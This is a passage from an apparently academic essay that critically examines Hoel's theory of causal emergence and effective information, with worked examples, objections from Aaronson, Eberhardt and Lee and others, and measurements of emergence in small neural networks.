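The detailed description also has higher EI in systems that come close to this. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), describes a circuit of nine deterministic gates that together compute "exclusive or". The gates merge few states, with a degeneracy of 0.17. The circuit has an EI of 7.43 bits when described gate by gate, but only 2 bits when described as a single "exclusive or" gate.

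This limit could matter for physics. Walker (2016), in *More is Not Just Different, its Causal*, points out that physicists' deepest laws are reversible, whereas the examples of causal emergence use irreversible operations such as AND. Walker asks whether emergence can still occur if we start from the deepest level. Hoel considers it an open question whether physical systems are one-to-one at the lowest level. Hoel argues that even if they are, the theory could help scientists choose a level of description when the lowest level they can observe or control is noisy.

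The limit is less of a problem for the claim that B2 has a higher EI than its neurons, because a network can merge activations whatever happens in the physics of the chip. But that claim doesn't establish that B2 has a higher EI than every lower level. As in Block's drainage objection, the comparison leaves out the levels below the neurons.

### The comparison with channel coding

Hoel's 2017 paper explains causal emergence through Claude Shannon's work on communication. A channel, such as a noisy telephone line, turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. The mutual information between input and output depends on those probabilities and on how often the sender uses each input. Shannon defined the channel's capacity as the highest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, and showed that a suitable code allows reliable communication at any rate below that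 capacity.

In Hoel's comparison, interventions are the inputs, their effects are the outputs and a coarse description is a code. Suppose we want to send the message 00 10 11 01 00 11 through the scattering system, using a for 00, b for 01, c for 10 and d for 11. This takes six steps, and four of the six symbols are a, b or c, each of which arrives correctly only a third of the time. The probability that the whole message arrives correctly is therefore 1 in 81.

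We could instead send one digit at a time, using a, b or c for 0 and d for 1. The message then takes twelve steps, but it always arrives correctly. This coarse code conveys 1 bit per step, while the detailed code conveys only 0.81 of the 2 bits sent per step.

Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any permitted description of the system can reach. Causal capacity can't exceed the channel capacity and may fall short of it, because a sender can choose any input probabilities, whereas a grouping allows only certain ones. If modellers can also leave out states or variables, they have more ways to adjust the intervention distribution and can come closer to the channel capacity.

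But leaving states out weakens the connection with high-level causes. One of Hoel's examples has eight states. Six of them lead to any of the eight at random, and each of the other two always leads to itself. The EI is 0.63 bits for the whole system and 1 bit if we consider only the two stable states. Hoel counts the two-state description as coarse because it has fewer states, although it doesn't group any states together. In the scattering system, a sender who used only a and d would also convey 1 bit per step if the receiver read any output other than d as 0. The coding analogy explains why a smaller set of interventions can be more informative, but not why that set should consist of multiply realized states.

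### Searching for the best grouping

The theory selects the grouping with the highest EI, which can vary widely between groupings of the same system. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi study a system of four noisy AND gates with an EI of 1.15 bits. Their best grouping raises it to 1.55 bits, while another that Yuan and colleagues try lowers it to 0.18 bits. Most possible groupings are poor, and *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives the example of grouping a computer's logic gates at random.

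Hoel and colleagues restrict the search by requiring that a grouping not depend on which element is in which state. If two elements form a group, for example, (0,1) and (1,0) must count as the same coarse state. B2 meets this requirement, but L distinguishes the two states and so is excluded before anyone calculates its EI. L would also have been rejected on its EI.

Even with such a rule, the number of groupings grows quickly. Systems of one, two, three and four on/off elements require 1, 5, 27 and 180 calculations of EI, according to Hoel's thesis. Without the rule, there would be more than 10 billion ways to group the sixteen states of the four-element system. In one example, Hoel and colleagues follow nine elements over two time steps, which gives 2^18, or 262,144, states. They couldn't search all the groupings, so they assumed from the results for smaller systems that the one they had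 chosen was the best.

If the detailed description has a higher EI than log2 of the number of coarse states, no grouping with that many states can have a higher EI, so there is no need to search for one. For other systems, researchers need an approximate method, such as the one in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022), which trains a neural network to find a good grouping from data. The paper also warns that the search can find a trivial answer, in which the coarse variables stay the same from one step to the next. Their EI is then high only because the grouping has thrown away everything that changes.

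A grouping can also have a high EI without accurately describing the detailed system. As *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes, the original search doesn't penalize errors that the grouping introduces, and later methods add a requirement that coarse states predict detailed ones to a set accuracy. A causal abstraction instead requires that interventions on the two levels give matching results, so the grouping with the highest EI need not be one.

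### Exclusion in the other direction

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accept Kim's principle that causes at two levels would be counted twice, but use it to defend high-level causes. Their argument has four steps:

- The detailed level fixes everything at the coarse level, which adds no causal ingredients of its own.
- In a given system at a given time, causation occurs at only one level.
- That level is the one with the highest EI.
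- In some systems, a coarse level has the highest EI.

They conclude that in those systems, "optimal macro causation must exclude micro causation". On this view, the division of science into fields from microphysics to macroeconomics may reflect real differences in causal strength, not just convenience. In *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Quanta Magazine, 2017), Hoel says that causal emergence is a way of claiming that a description in terms of agents is "really real". Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025).

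The conclusion resembles the downward exclusion that List and Menzies defend, and Hoel notes in his thesis that they too treat the merging of causes as a possible reason to disqualify the lower level. In the pairs network, both approaches can exclude the pattern (1,0) in favour of B2. But List and Menzies have to decide which alternative state is nearest, whereas EI gives every alternative equal weight. Equal weighting removes the dispute about similarity but makes the verdict depend on how many alternatives there are.

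Kim would presumably reject the third step. In the merging system, being in state b is sufficient for the next state to be a, so G adds nothing to what the detailed level already causes. Kim could accept that G has a higher EI and still hold that b produced the effect. To reply, Hoel and colleagues would have to argue that causing an effect consists in making a difference to it, and that only the level with the largest average difference is a cause. Woodward accepts something like the first claim but not the second, so he can count both B2 and its neurons as causes.

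It is also unclear how a measure of a whole system can support a conclusion about a single event. Hoel and colleagues define a state's effect information as a measure of how much its effects differ from the average effects of all the states. EI is the average of these values. We can use effect information to compare the two levels of the pairs network, again with the first pair matching.

| Second pair | Effect information of the neurons' pattern | Effect information of B2 |
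|---|---|---|
| matches | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| differs | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |

When the second pair differs, B2 has the higher value. When it matches, the pattern (0,0) has the higher value, even though (0,0) is the only realizer of "matches" and so both descriptions pick out the same state of the network. If the higher value determined the cause in each case, B2 would exclude the neurons in the first case and the neurons would exclude B2 in the second. Hoel and colleagues avoid this by comparing averages over the whole system, and B2 has the higher average. But Kim asked what caused the score on one particular input, and the average is the same for every input.

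## Whether more effective information means more causal power

Grouping states a, b and c into a single state G raised the effective information (EI) of the scattering and merging systems from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. Critics object that these two numbers come from different experiments. The four-state measurement sets each state with probability 1/4. Since a, b and c all count as G, it also sets G with probability 3/4 and d with probability 1/4. Suppose we keep those probabilities for the grouped system. G still always leads to G and d to d, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the outcome:

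3/4 × log2(4/3) + 1/4 × log2(4) = 0.81 bits

The gain is gone, and it also disappears if we give the four states the probabilities that the grouped measurement uses, because they then carry 1 bit too.

| Probabilities of the interventions | Bits carried by the four states | Bits carried by G and d |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 each for a, b, c and d | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1/6 each for a, b and c; 1/2 for d | 1 | 1 |

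The two levels have the same value in each row. The gain in the theory of causal emergence comes from comparing the four-state number in the first row with the grouped number in the second.

### Why grouping cannot add information

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that nobody can increase the information in a signal by processing it. Let X be the detailed cause and Y the detailed effect, and let M and N be their grouped versions. We can calculate M from X and N from Y, so

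I(M;N) ≤ I(X;N) ≤ I(X;Y)

To see why the first step holds, we can split the information that X carries about N into two parts:

I(X;N) = I(M;N) + I(X;N|M)

The last term is the information the realizer adds about N once M is known. It can't be negative, so M never carries more information about N than X does. The second step follows in the same way. The theorem applies only if all four variables share one joint probability distribution, but EI uses a different distribution at each level.

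So when both levels use the same probabilities, a grouping can carry at most as much information about N as the low-level states it groups. The two amounts are equal when the last term is zero, which happens when all the realizers of each high-level state have the same effect on N. This is Woodward's conditional irrelevance, stated in terms of information.

B2 ties with the neurons. Suppose the first pair matches and the four possible inputs for the second pair are equally likely. Then (h3,h4) is (0,0) half the time and (1,0) or (0,1) a quarter of the time each, and both the neurons and B2 carry 1 bit about the answer. B2 led by 0.08 bits earlier because the EI calculation sets the three patterns equally often, which the inputs don't do. L records only whether h3 is larger than h4 and carries 0.31 bits, so it loses information.

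### Which probabilities to use

In his ironically titled blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the gain in effective information (EI) "a normalization issue". In his example, the first seven of eight states lead to state 1, and the eighth leads to itself. EI is 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit if we group the first seven. But anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the grouped one, so they can predict what happens next at least as well as someone who knows only the grouped state.

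Aaronson accepts that high-level causes exist, such as when people scratch their noses because they itch. The disagreement is over whether such causes pose a problem for the view that physics fixes everything.

If the merging system has seven interchangeable states instead of three, its EI falls from 0.81 bits to 0.54, although an experimenter can bring about the same two outcomes in both versions. So EI at the detailed level may be low only because we have counted many states that do the same thing.

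In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel defends giving all the states at a level equal probability. He argues that to measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, we compare "up" with "down" and don't weight either by the number of atoms in it. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) add that if the higher level inherited its probabilities from the lower one, measuring it would only be observing an experiment done at the lower level. They want the equivalent of a separate randomized trial at each level.

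The point about atoms seems right, but it also counts against equal probabilities at the lower level, where the number of interchangeable states does affect the result. Inherited probabilities also do not seem to make the high-level measurement an observation rather than an intervention. Putting the system into state b is one way of putting it into G, so an experimenter who sets all four states equally often is still intervening on G, but more often than on d.

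If we grant each level its own probabilities anyway, it seems fair to choose the ones that maximize the information that level can carry. That maximum is 1 bit both for the four states and for G and d, so this comparison is also a tie.

Hoel's 2017 paper suggested that nature might drive a system into each of its high-level states with equal probability. Aaronson replies that nature could just as well supply many other distributions. A reviewer of *Causal Emergence* saw nothing wrong with Hoel's choice, but thought it suited only people who care about a mechanism in itself and not about what the system actually does. A researcher who wants to explain a neural network's answers usually cares about what the network does on real inputs.

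### Explanations and powers

Another worry would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst argues in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020) that EI measures how well an intervention predicts what follows, and so how good a causal explanation is. Many people who hope for causal emergence want something stronger, such as mental states with causal powers beyond those of the brain states that realize them.

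Dewhurst thinks supervenience rules out reading higher EI as more causal power. Anyone who intervenes on G also intervenes on a, b or c. If the intervention had more power at the high level, there should be a matching change at the low level. But grouping the states only changes how we describe the system.

In the pairs network, setting B2 to 1 and setting (h3,h4) to (0,0) are the same act, yet its effect information was 1 bit under the first description and 1.58 bits under the second. The numbers differ because the first description compares the act with one alternative and the second compares it with two. A power that belonged to the state itself wouldn't depend on the number of alternatives in the description.

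Dewhurst still finds EI useful because it could help scientists find what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns". Roughly, these are regularities that support predictions and that a high-level description captures more efficiently than a complete list of low-level states. How efficiently a description captures a pattern is objective, even though which pattern we look for may depend on our interests.

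Dewhurst also concedes that if causation consists only of relations of this kind, causal emergence would be real in a weak sense. Kim would reject that view of causation because he thinks causation requires production. Woodward's account doesn't require a gain in EI, since B2 would still pass the intervention test if its EI were lower than that of its neurons.

### Groups whose members have different effects

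In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee argue that the theory can select high-level variables that nobody can set in a well-defined way. Total cholesterol is the usual example.

Changing one state of the merging system produces the problem. Suppose c leads to a with probability 0.8 and to d with probability 0.2, while a and b still always lead to a, and d to d. The four states have an EI of 0.70 bits. Of the fifteen ways to group them, including keeping them all separate and putting them all together, grouping a, b and c again gives the highest EI, 0.82 bits.

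But the effect of setting this system to G depends on whether we do it through a, b or c. The next state is never d if we use a or b, but it is d one time in five if we use c. The theory's average over the three is one time in fifteen, which isn't correct for any of them.

Eberhardt and Lee's other objection is that the result depends on whether we group states or skip time steps first. In the altered system, suppose we start in a, b or c with equal probability. After two steps, the detailed system is in d with probability 1/15, because only c can lead there and the system never returns to c. If we group first and apply the grouped rule twice, the probability is 29/225, almost twice as high. The grouped rule is calculated as if a, b and c were equally likely at every step, but after the first step they no longer are.

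One reviewer of their paper doubted that ambiguity was a serious problem. The reviewer argued that grouping states with opposite effects should lower the measured causal power, so the theory would not select such a group. This holds for L, which has low EI. In the altered system, however, the penalty for including c is smaller than the gain from having fewer states.

*A Law of Emergence* (2025) defends a form of averaging. It sets the high-level variable and otherwise leaves the detailed state as random as possible, arguing that this adds no arbitrary assumptions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead treats the probabilities of the realizers as further information about how an intervention is carried out. Without that information, it compares two models by the worst case. In the altered system, that is c, for which the averaged prediction is off by 13 percentage points.

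None of this affects B2, because every realizer of "differs" produces the same answer when B1 is held fixed. So the objection applies only to using EI to choose high-level variables.

### A dozen measures of causation

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, reply that the gain is not peculiar to EI. They examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found that nearly all combine two quantities. For a cause c and an effect e, these are

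- sufficiency = P(e | c)
- necessity = 1 − P(e | a cause other than c)

The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, proposed a measure that equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Dividing this by the sufficiency gives a measure based on David Lewis's work, and dividing it by the necessity gives the psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure.

Comolatti and Hoel's main test used a system with sixteen states in two groups of eight. The system always jumps from one group to the other, so the grouped version is perfectly predictable however random the detailed one is. They varied how random the detailed jumps were and how often they converged on the same state. Every measure was higher for the grouped version in some of these conditions, most often when the detailed jumps were very random or often converged.

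They also tried three intervention distributions. One sets every state equally often, another uses the frequencies the system settles into by itself, and the third, which they prefer, sets only states close to the actual one. Equal probabilities can bring in absurd alternatives. For example, if a houseplant dies because a friend didn't water it as promised, we would blame the Queen of England as much as the friend, since she could have watered it too. But using only close states raises the problem that List and Menzies faced, because someone has to decide which states are closest.

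The published version, *Consilience in Causation* (2025), reports one exception, which occurs when EI uses the system's natural frequencies. EI is then ordinary mutual information and shows no average gain, as the data processing inequality requires. Comolatti and Hoel answer that mutual information doesn't measure causation. In a ring of components that each copy their neighbour, mutual information is zero if all the components always start in the same state, even though each still controls the next. This is a good reason not to rely on natural frequencies, but it doesn't answer the objection from inherited probabilities, because in that calculation the experimenter sets all four states at random.

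Agreement among a dozen measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures are all built from sufficiency and necessity. If grouping raises either one, most of the measures will rise together.

Still, some of these gains survive Aaronson's objection. In the merging system, b is sufficient for a, but its necessity is only 1/3 when we set the states equally often, because two of the other three states also lead to a. Eells's measure is therefore 1/3. For G the measure is 1, whatever probabilities we give to G and d, because d, the only alternative to G, never leads to G.

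The gain arises because a and c could have had the same effect as b. The detailed level treats them as separate causes, while grouping treats all three as the same cause. Necessity is therefore a graded version of List and Menzies's second condition, that the effect would be absent if the cause were absent. Weslake's reply to them also applies here, since b can have caused the outcome even if c would have caused it in b's place.

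### The revised theory

Hoel built a new theory on these two quantities in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which the journal *Patterns* published in January 2026. Each level of description gets a score between 0 and 1. Hoel calculates it either as sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, averaged over all the system's transitions, or as determinism minus degeneracy. The second version is what the original theory called effectiveness, so

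score = EI / log2 n

where n is the number of states. The revision thus drops the factor for size.

It also no longer picks out a single best level. Hoel follows a path from the detailed description to coarser ones and records how much the score rises at each step. Each rise is the causal contribution of the level reached, and causal emergence is the sum of the rises. In the merging system, with equal probabilities at each level, the four separate states score 0.41. Grouping a with b raises the score to 0.58, and adding c raises it to 1. The detailed level contributes 0.41, the intermediate one 0.17 and the coarsest 0.42. The scattering system has the same scores.

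Hoel also uses entropy to measure how evenly the rises are spread across the steps of a path, and calls the result emergent complexity. Here it is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1, because both steps contribute a good deal. If one step had contributed everything, it would be 0.

Hoel's revised theory changes his answer to Kim. The original theory held that the level with the highest EI excluded the others, but Hoel now finds it counterintuitive that a coarse description could deprive the detailed level of its causal role. In the revised theory, the detailed level keeps its contribution and the higher levels add theirs. Hoel accepts that a high-level description may be fully reducible to the level below, but says the description's gain in score is not reducible.

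### The eight-state case

*Causal Emergence 2.0* includes a system designed to show what EI misses. It has eight states in two blocks of four, and each state leads at random to one of the four in its own block. The next state has an entropy of 3 bits overall and 2 bits once we know the current state, so EI is 1 bit. If we group each block into a single state, each grouped state leads to itself. EI is still 1 bit, but the new score rises from 0.33 to 1.

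The choice of probabilities doesn't matter here because the blocks are the same size, so setting the eight states equally often also sets the blocks equally often. In this sense, Hoel is right that the revised theory can find causal emergence without the assumption that Aaronson criticized. But both levels carry 1 bit, and the score triples only because we divide that bit by log2 8 = 3 at the detailed level and by log2 2 = 1 at the grouped one.

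Hoel then raises the probability that each state leads to itself, until all eight always do. The gain in score from grouping shrinks to zero, as it should, because the detailed level is then one-to-one. Halfway through, each state leads to itself with probability 0.625 and to each of the others in its block with probability 0.125. At that point the eight states carry 1.45 bits and the two blocks still carry 1. The grouped level therefore carries less information but scores higher, at 1 compared with 0.48 for the detailed level.

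### The merging system under the new score

We can now repeat the calculation from the start of the section with the new score. Each of the four states has probability 1/4, and a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its states.

| Description of the merging system | Bits carried | Score with inherited probabilities | Score with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and d separate | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
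| a and b grouped | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| a, b and c grouped | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

The score rises from 0.41 to 0.81 even with inherited probabilities, so the revised theory passes a test that the original fails. But every row has the same 0.81 bits, and the score rises only because this number is divided by the logarithm of four, then three, then two.

A higher score probably doesn't mean more causal power. Suppose a dial has 256 positions, but the lower half all turn a lamp off and the upper half all turn it fully on. Set at random, the dial carries 1 bit and scores 1/8, because the score divides that 1 bit by log2 256, which is 8. An ordinary switch also carries 1 bit but scores 1. The switch is simpler, and a manual that described the dial as having two settings would be better than one that listed all 256. But a person with the dial can do everything a person with the switch can. The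 score measures the share of a description's distinctions that make a difference, rather than the size of that difference.

The version based on sufficiency and necessity doesn't divide by the number of states, so this criticism doesn't apply to it directly. In the merging system its value rises from 0.5 to 1, even with inherited probabilities. It also handles the pairs network better than effect information does. The table assumes that the first pair matches and that the four inputs for the second pair are equally likely.

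| What we set | Bits carried about the answer | Average sufficiency plus necessity, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern in h3 and h4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 0.31 | 0.33 |

When the second pair matches, (0,0) and B2 = 1 now both score 1, as they should, since they are the same state. When it differs, the exact pattern scores 0.67 and B2 scores 1. So B2's entire advantage comes from the fact that (1,0) and (0,1) could replace each other.

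That is a real fact about the network, and it helps explain why a researcher would mention B2 instead of the exact pattern. To infer greater causal power from it, Hoel must also claim that a cause is weaker if something else could have had the same effect. People don't usually reason that way about ordinary causes. For example, cutting a copy of a key doesn't make the original any less effective at opening the lock.

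### Sharing causation among all the groupings

A single path leaves out most of the possible groupings. We grouped a with b and then added c, but we could have started with b and c, which would have assigned the contribution of 0.17 to a different group. Hoel suggests taking the longest path to the grouping with the highest score, but here three paths are equally long.

Jansma and Hoel score every possible grouping of a system's states. A grouping's contribution is how much its score exceeds the best score of any finer grouping it contains, or zero if it doesn't exceed that score. Usually very few groupings contribute. In a five-state system with one starting state, two states that form a cycle, and two end states, only five of the 52 possible groupings contribute. The grouping that separates start, cycle and end contributes the most. Jansma and Hoel also show how to build systems in which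 only one of 877 groupings contributes.

In the merging system, five of the fifteen descriptions contribute. The separate states contribute 0.41, each of the three ways to pair up two of a, b and c contributes 0.17, and the grouping of all three contributes 0.42. These add up to 1.35, although no level can score more than 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions generally don't sum to the maximum score. They suggest that later work could use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among players.

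Until someone finds such a method, it is misleading to think of a fixed amount of causation divided among the levels. This weakens the revised answer to Kim, because a positive contribution shows only that a coarser description scores higher than the finer ones, not that part of the effect still lacked a cause.

### Closure as a rival criterion

Before scoring a grouping, *Causal Emergence 2.0* checks that the grouping describes the system accurately. It starts the system in each state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and discards the grouping if the levels ever give different probabilities. This rule would reject the ambiguous grouping in the altered merging system, which would meet Eberhardt and Lee's objection. Jansma and Hoel drop the rule because they found it made no significant difference to their results. But it does make a difference in the altered system, where the group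 of a, b and c would contribute 0.32 without it.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues make a condition of this kind the criterion itself. In *Software in the natural world* (2024) they look for levels that are closed under their own dynamics. A level is closed, roughly, if its present state predicts its next state as well as the detailed state would. Software is their model case, since a programmer can work out what a program will do next without knowing the voltages in the chip. In the notation used earlier, closure requires that

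I(X;N|M) = 0

which is also the condition for M to lose none of the information that X carries about N. G and d are closed in the merging system, but not in the altered one, where it helps to know whether G is c. As long as every detailed state has some chance of occurring, the exact probabilities make no difference to whether a level is closed. Closure thus avoids the dispute over intervention distributions altogether.

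Hoel objects that closure shows only that a high-level description is valid, not that it adds anything. At the end of the eight-state experiment, when every state leads only to itself, the two blocks are perfectly closed but contribute nothing to the score. All 4,140 ways of grouping those eight states are closed, including many that nobody would want to use. In any system, the grouping that puts all the states together is also closed, since its one state always leads to itself.

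So we can't choose a level by closure alone, but we can use closure to determine whether we may use a level on its own. A score such as Hoel's could then help us choose among the closed levels. Neither has to measure extra causal power to be useful.

The pairs network doesn't return to its earlier states, but a similar condition applies to each step of its forward pass. B1 and B2 meet this condition because they screen off the neurons from C. We can therefore say that B1 and B2 determine the answer on ordinary inputs without omitting anything that matters to the answer, and without claiming that B2 has more causal power than h3 and h4.

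## Measurements of causal emergence in artificial networks

The standard examples of causal emergence are systems with a few states and known rules. A layer of a trained network has real-valued neurons and too many possible states to list, so researchers have to estimate its effective information (EI) by sampling. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) made the first attempt at this in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*.

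### Noise injected into layers

They set every neuron in one layer to a random activation, independently of the others, and recorded how the next layer responded. Each measurement used ten million samples. To keep the mutual information finite, they divided each neuron's range into equal intervals called bins. The number of bins affects the size of EI but did not change how EI rose and fell with a connection's weight.

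Many networks use a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The EI of a single connection into a sigmoid neuron peaks at a moderate weight of about 2.7. With a much larger weight, the receiving neuron's output is close to 1 for almost any output of the sending neuron. The largest weights in a network are therefore not necessarily its strongest causal connections.

Marrow and colleagues split a layer's EI into two parts:

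EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection would transmit if it were the only one. Degeneracy is the amount lost because several connections lead to the same neuron. In the pairs network, for example, g4 adds h3 and h4. If noise sets h3 and h4 independently to 0 or 1, each connection alone would transmit 1 bit, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. But the sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, which gives an EI of only 1.5 bits. The degeneracy is the missing half-bit, the information about whether a sum of 1 came from (1,0) or (0,1), the two realizers of "differs".

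The trained networks were very small. One was trained on the Iris data set to sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements, and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other was trained on the MNIST data set to recognize handwritten digits. To keep the calculation manageable, Marrow and colleagues shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels and kept only the digits 0 to 4, so this network had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. They trained each network three times from different starting weights.

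EI changed most when the loss, a measure of the network's error, was falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat once a network began to overfit, improving on its training examples but not on new ones. In many runs, the hidden and output layers first became more sensitive and later more degenerate. The digit network's layers also moved further apart on these two measures than the flower network's did. When Marrow and colleagues added unnecessary layers to the digit network, those layers hardly changed during training.

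These results are weaker evidence about learning than they may seem. With the noise and the bins fixed, EI depends only on the weights, and gradient descent changes the weights most when the loss is steepest, so we would expect EI to change at about the same time as the loss, whatever EI measures. The noise also puts neurons into combinations that no input produces, which matters to anyone who doubts that all interventions should be equally probable.

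Marrow and colleagues compared layers with one another and early training with late training. They did not group a layer's states into high-level variables and compare the two levels, so they did not test whether a trained network shows causal emergence.

Later work has not filled this gap. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel cites the 2020 results as a reason to think the revised theory could help interpret neural networks, but does not apply it to one. *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (2024) measures language models at two levels, but with different variables. It compares how much information passes from one transformer block to the next in representations of single tokens (words or parts of words) with how much passes in representations that draw on the whole sequence.

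General searches for work on EI in neural networks found no study that measures EI for a variable already confirmed by interchange intervention, though a narrower search might find one.

### Effective information in the pairs network

We can make that measurement for the pairs network, where interchange interventions have confirmed both B1 and B2. Inputs of 0 and 1 can put the first hidden layer in nine states. In one of them both pairs match, and in four both pairs differ, so five states lead to C = 1 and four to C = 0. If we set the nine states equally often, the layer's EI is the entropy of that split:

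5/9 × log2(9/5) + 4/9 × log2(9/4) = 0.991 bits

B1 and B2 have four combinations of values, two for each answer, so their EI is 1 bit. On Hoel's original measure, the network therefore shows causal emergence of 0.009 bits. It was 0.08 bits when we held the first pair fixed, and is smaller here because the extra realizers of "differs" now add to both answers.

If we choose all sixteen inputs equally often instead, each combination of B1 and B2 occurs a quarter of the time. Both levels then carry 1 bit, so the gain disappears.

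The result also depends on which effect we measure and on whether we allow states that no input produces. The table adds two variations. One measures the effect on the second hidden layer, g1 to g4, instead of on C. The other sets each of h1 to h4 independently to 0 or 1, as Marrow and colleagues' noise would with two bins.

| What we set | Bits about C | Bits about g1 to g4 |
|---|---|---|
| The nine ordinary states of h1 to h4, equally often | 0.991 | 1.84 |
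| h1 to h4, each independently 0 or 1 | 0.954 | 3 |
| h1 to h4, through equally likely inputs | 1 | 2 |
| B1 and B2, each combination equally often | 1 | 2 |

With independent noise, B1 and B2 still have slightly more EI than the neurons if we measure the effect on C. If we measure the effect on the next layer, the neurons have one bit more, because that layer responds differently to a sum of 2 than to a sum of 1, and B1 and B2 don't record the difference. Finer bins would make this gap larger. So in the same network, B1 and B2 can have more EI than the neurons, the same amount, or less, although they pass the same interchange interventions in every case.

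As in the merging system, extra interchangeable realizers would lower the neurons' EI. If "differs" had ten realizers in each pair instead of two, 101 of the layer's 121 ordinary states would lead to yes and 20 to no. The layer's EI about C would fall to 0.65 bits, and causal emergence would rise from 0.009 to 0.35 bits.

A study of EI in a larger trained network would have to make all these choices. Distributed alignment search could supply the high-level variables, but researchers would still have to choose the bins, the noise and the effect. If the effect were a whole layer, the neurons would usually have higher EI than two yes-or-no high-level variables, simply because two such variables can't carry more than 2 bits.

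### An artificial agent at two scales

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, did compare two levels of one network, using a different measure. Their simulated agent moves left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others, and it makes the right choice 97.7% of the time. At the coarse scale, its network has seven on/off elements: two sensors, three hidden elements (A, B and C) and two motors. At the fine scale, it has 72 logic gates. Each hidden element and motor corresponds to a group of 10 to 17 gates, which takes four steps to do what the coarse element does in one.

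The measure comes from integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. Researchers use it to find the earlier states that best account for an event, and then to determine whether the event has a cause as a whole or only separate causes for its parts. Albantakis and colleagues applied it to one movement to the left, when the first motor was on and the second was off.

| What happened | Cause at the gate level | Cause at the coarse level |
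|---|---|---|
| First motor on | Both inputs to its output gate were on (2.0 bits) | First sensor off, A off, C on (1.30 bits) |
| Second motor off | One input to its output gate was off (0.415 bits) | A off (0.25 bits) |
| Both together | None | First sensor off, A off, C on (0.35 bits) |

Each separate cause is weaker at the coarse level, but only the coarse level has a cause for the combination of two motor states that makes the agent move left. Albantakis and colleagues accept that someone could predict the movement from the gates alone. They argue that prediction isn't causal explanation, and that the gates don't explain why the two motor states occurred together.

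However, the coarse causes in this agent are also gate-level events. The state of each coarse element is the state of its output gate at every fourth step, regardless of the other gates in the group, so "A off" means that one particular gate was off four steps earlier. The two motors have a common cause at the coarse level because both depend on A. The gate-level analysis finds none because it goes back only one step, to gates that the motors don't share. The comparison shows that a longer time step can reveal a common cause, but not that a multiply realized variable such as B2 has effects that its realizers lack.

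### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Most recent measurements of emergence in networks use information decomposition to compare a whole with its parts taken separately, rather than a fine description with a coarse one.

Two sources can provide three kinds of information about a target. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of our two eyes. We can still see colour with either eye closed, so that information is redundant. The information about depth that comes from combining the two views is synergistic.

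The four amounts add up to what the sources tell us jointly:

I(X1,X2;Y) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic

The information from X1 alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to X1, and the same goes for X2. That makes three equations for four unknown amounts, so we have to define one of them separately. Researchers have proposed many definitions, which often agree in practice but rest on incompatible principles. A common one sets the redundant information equal to the information from X1 alone or from X2 alone, whichever is smaller.

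The table applies that definition to the pairs network, with all sixteen inputs equally likely. None of these cases contains any unique information.

| Sources | Target | Each source alone | Both together | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h3 and h4 | B2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| h3 + h4 and h3 − h4 | B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B1 and B2 are purely synergistic with respect to C, since either one alone leaves the answer at even odds.

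The result for h3 and h4 depends on how redundancy is defined. Someone could argue that the two neurons share no information, because they are active on different inputs. If we set the redundant part to 0, each neuron has 0.31 bits of unique information, and the synergy falls to 0.38 bits.

The last row describes the same two neurons by their sum and their difference, as a rotation of the activations would, apart from scale. On ordinary inputs, the sum and the difference are each 0 exactly when the second pair matches. Each therefore determines B2, so information that was mostly synergistic becomes entirely redundant, whichever definition we choose.

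Mediano and colleagues regard this dependence on the choice of parts as a feature of the method, because a theory about wholes and parts should give different results for different parts. That is reasonable for a flock, which has obvious parts, but more awkward for a neural network. In the trained equality network, the two matches appeared only after researchers had rotated the activations. A high-level variable may therefore look synergistic only because we have described the layer neuron by neuron.

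### The measure Ψ

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, build a theory of causal emergence on this decomposition. They start with a feature V that supervenes on a system, as the centre of a flock supervenes on the positions of its birds. V is causally emergent if it provides information about the system's future that no single part provides. They prove that a system can have such a feature if and only if its parts have some synergy with respect to the system's future.

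In their simplest example, a row of bits changes at random, except that the number of 1s usually stays even or stays odd. Whether the number is even therefore helps to predict whether it will be even at the next step. But a single bit predicts nothing by itself, and its next value can't be predicted. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling. They call it downward causation when a feature of the whole predicts something about an individual part that no part predicts by itself.

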